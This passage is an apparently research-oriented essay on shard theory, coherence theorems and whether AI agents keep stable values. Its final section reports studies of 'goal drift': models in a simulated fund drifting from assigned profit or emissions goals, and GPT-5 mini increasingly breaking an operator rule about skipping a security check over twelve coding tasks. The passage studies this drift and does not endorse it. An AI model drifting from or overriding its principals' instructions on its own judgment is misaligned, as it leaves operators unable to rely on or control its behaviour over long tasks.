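In an online discussion, a reader asked Turner whether an agent made of shards would eventually maximise a single utility function. Turner mostly agreed that it would, and gave the example of an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. If its dog-shard makes it daydream about dogs at work, it may end up with fewer diamonds and fewer chances to look after dogs. Both shards would do better under a rule that stopped them from interfering with each other. Turner expects such an agent to find one if it has enough time and ability to modify itself.

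But Turner thinks of the resulting utility function as a tool the agent makes for its own decisions. The shards would reject a function if they could foresee that maximising it would lead to something they disliked, such as a universe filled with tiny objects that barely count as dogs or diamonds. They also wouldn't spend much effort on becoming consistent in situations they never expected to face. The reader still worried that shards might not be clever enough to choose a good function, that competition might force them to choose too early, and that a function that suited the shards might be bad for people.

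The AI researcher Richard Ngo has complained that shard theorists were so keen to argue against the picture of a rational maximiser that they neglected the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from shards. Turner replied that the question had received some attention, but that checking whether real networks contain shards at all had seemed more important at first, which led to the maze experiments.

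These losses are a reason an agent might want to fix its weights, but they don't determine which weights it would choose. If the forager fixed its weights in the morning, it would keep (1, 1) and spend every winter at A, but if it did so in the evening, it would keep (1, 2) and go to B. Strotz compared a person over time to a series of different people, and doubted that anyone could say whose preferences should count. In shard theory, the weights might depend on which shards are active when the agent modifies itself, since an inactive shard can't influence the decision.

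Some writers argue that the agent must maximise expected utility, because *coherence theorems* show that any agent that doesn't will lose out. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem shows this. For example, an agent that can't rank some pairs of options can avoid sure losses by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Gustafsson considers a related policy of following a plan unless you prefer to abandon it, and replies that it is hard to see what would be irrational about abandoning it. But an agent that follows the policy avoids the loss, whether or not rationality requires the policy.

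The same gap affects predictions about AI systems. Gustafsson assumes that if preferences would force an agent into an irrational choice in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. That may be a reasonable standard for judging preferences, but a possible loss doesn't change an agent. The weights will settle only if the agent actually suffers such losses and then training, or the agent itself, corrects the cause. A forager that never meets the trader could keep its shifting weights indefinitely.

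These theorems are also hard to apply to shifting weights, because the forager has a complete and transitive ranking at every moment. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, point out that the most convincing arguments for maximising expected utility require a stable set of values. They study agents that work out their values in more detail before acting, and prove that doing so has a positive expected benefit under fairly general conditions.

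In one example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. At first, any gain for one looks like a loss for the other. They then realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so both can have what they want. Two values inside one agent might resolve a conflict this way. The agent would then become more consistent by changing what each value scores, and its final utility function might not be a fixed-weight sum of the original scores.

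### Do AI agents' priorities drift during long tasks?

When language models work on tasks with many steps, their priorities sometimes change. Researchers call this *goal drift*, and *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still describes it as a way agents fail on long tasks.

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) presents an early test in which a model manages a fund in a simulated stock market. The model receives instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, followed by news and emails that favour the other goal. In some runs, it first had to pursue the other goal temporarily as a means to its main one. All four models drifted from their assigned goal to some extent, and they drifted further when this phase was longer.

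The researchers tested whether the models were only losing track of instructions that were far back in the text. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

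Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, mostly from 2025. These showed almost no drift over 30 steps when the only pressure came from news and emails. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the versions of the experiment.

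This is better evidence of shifting priorities than the emails are, because another model's bad trades don't change the assigned goal, though they might suggest how to interpret it. GPT-5-mini drifted only when its instructions didn't say explicitly that it had to use the whole budget, including money already invested. In another version, many models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones, which looks more like inertia than a change in how much they valued profits.

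Menon and colleagues also measured directly which instructions the models prioritized, by having a user contradict the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B ranked third in sticking to the original goal, but was among the models that drifted most easily after a takeover. So the weight a model gives its instructions in a short test may not stay the same in a long task.

Drift can also depend on what the model already values. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row, along with a rule that favoured one value over another. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by skipping a security check, but the code contained comments in favour of doing the check. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in all ten runs. GPT-5 mini drifted much less when the rule favoured security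 and the comments favoured speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the rule in either direction.

We could describe GPT-5 mini's behaviour as a weight on security that grew from task to task. However, some of the comments reported security reviews or warnings from auditors, so an agent with fixed weights might have behaved the same way because it became more convinced that the rule was dangerous. Drift was smaller without the comments. In one such case, GPT-5 mini still broke a rule more often over time, but a second model checked for deliberate violations and found none, so these breaches may have been ordinary mistakes.

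None of these experiments shows dynamic inconsistency in the strict sense, because the researchers didn't ask the agents for a plan. To test for it, they could show an agent all twelve tasks and the comments at the start, and ask what it would do at each step. If the agent said it would follow the rule throughout, then broke it at the ninth task without having learned anything new, its weights would probably have shifted. If it said it would break the rule once the warnings became serious enough, and then did, it would only be carrying out its plan.
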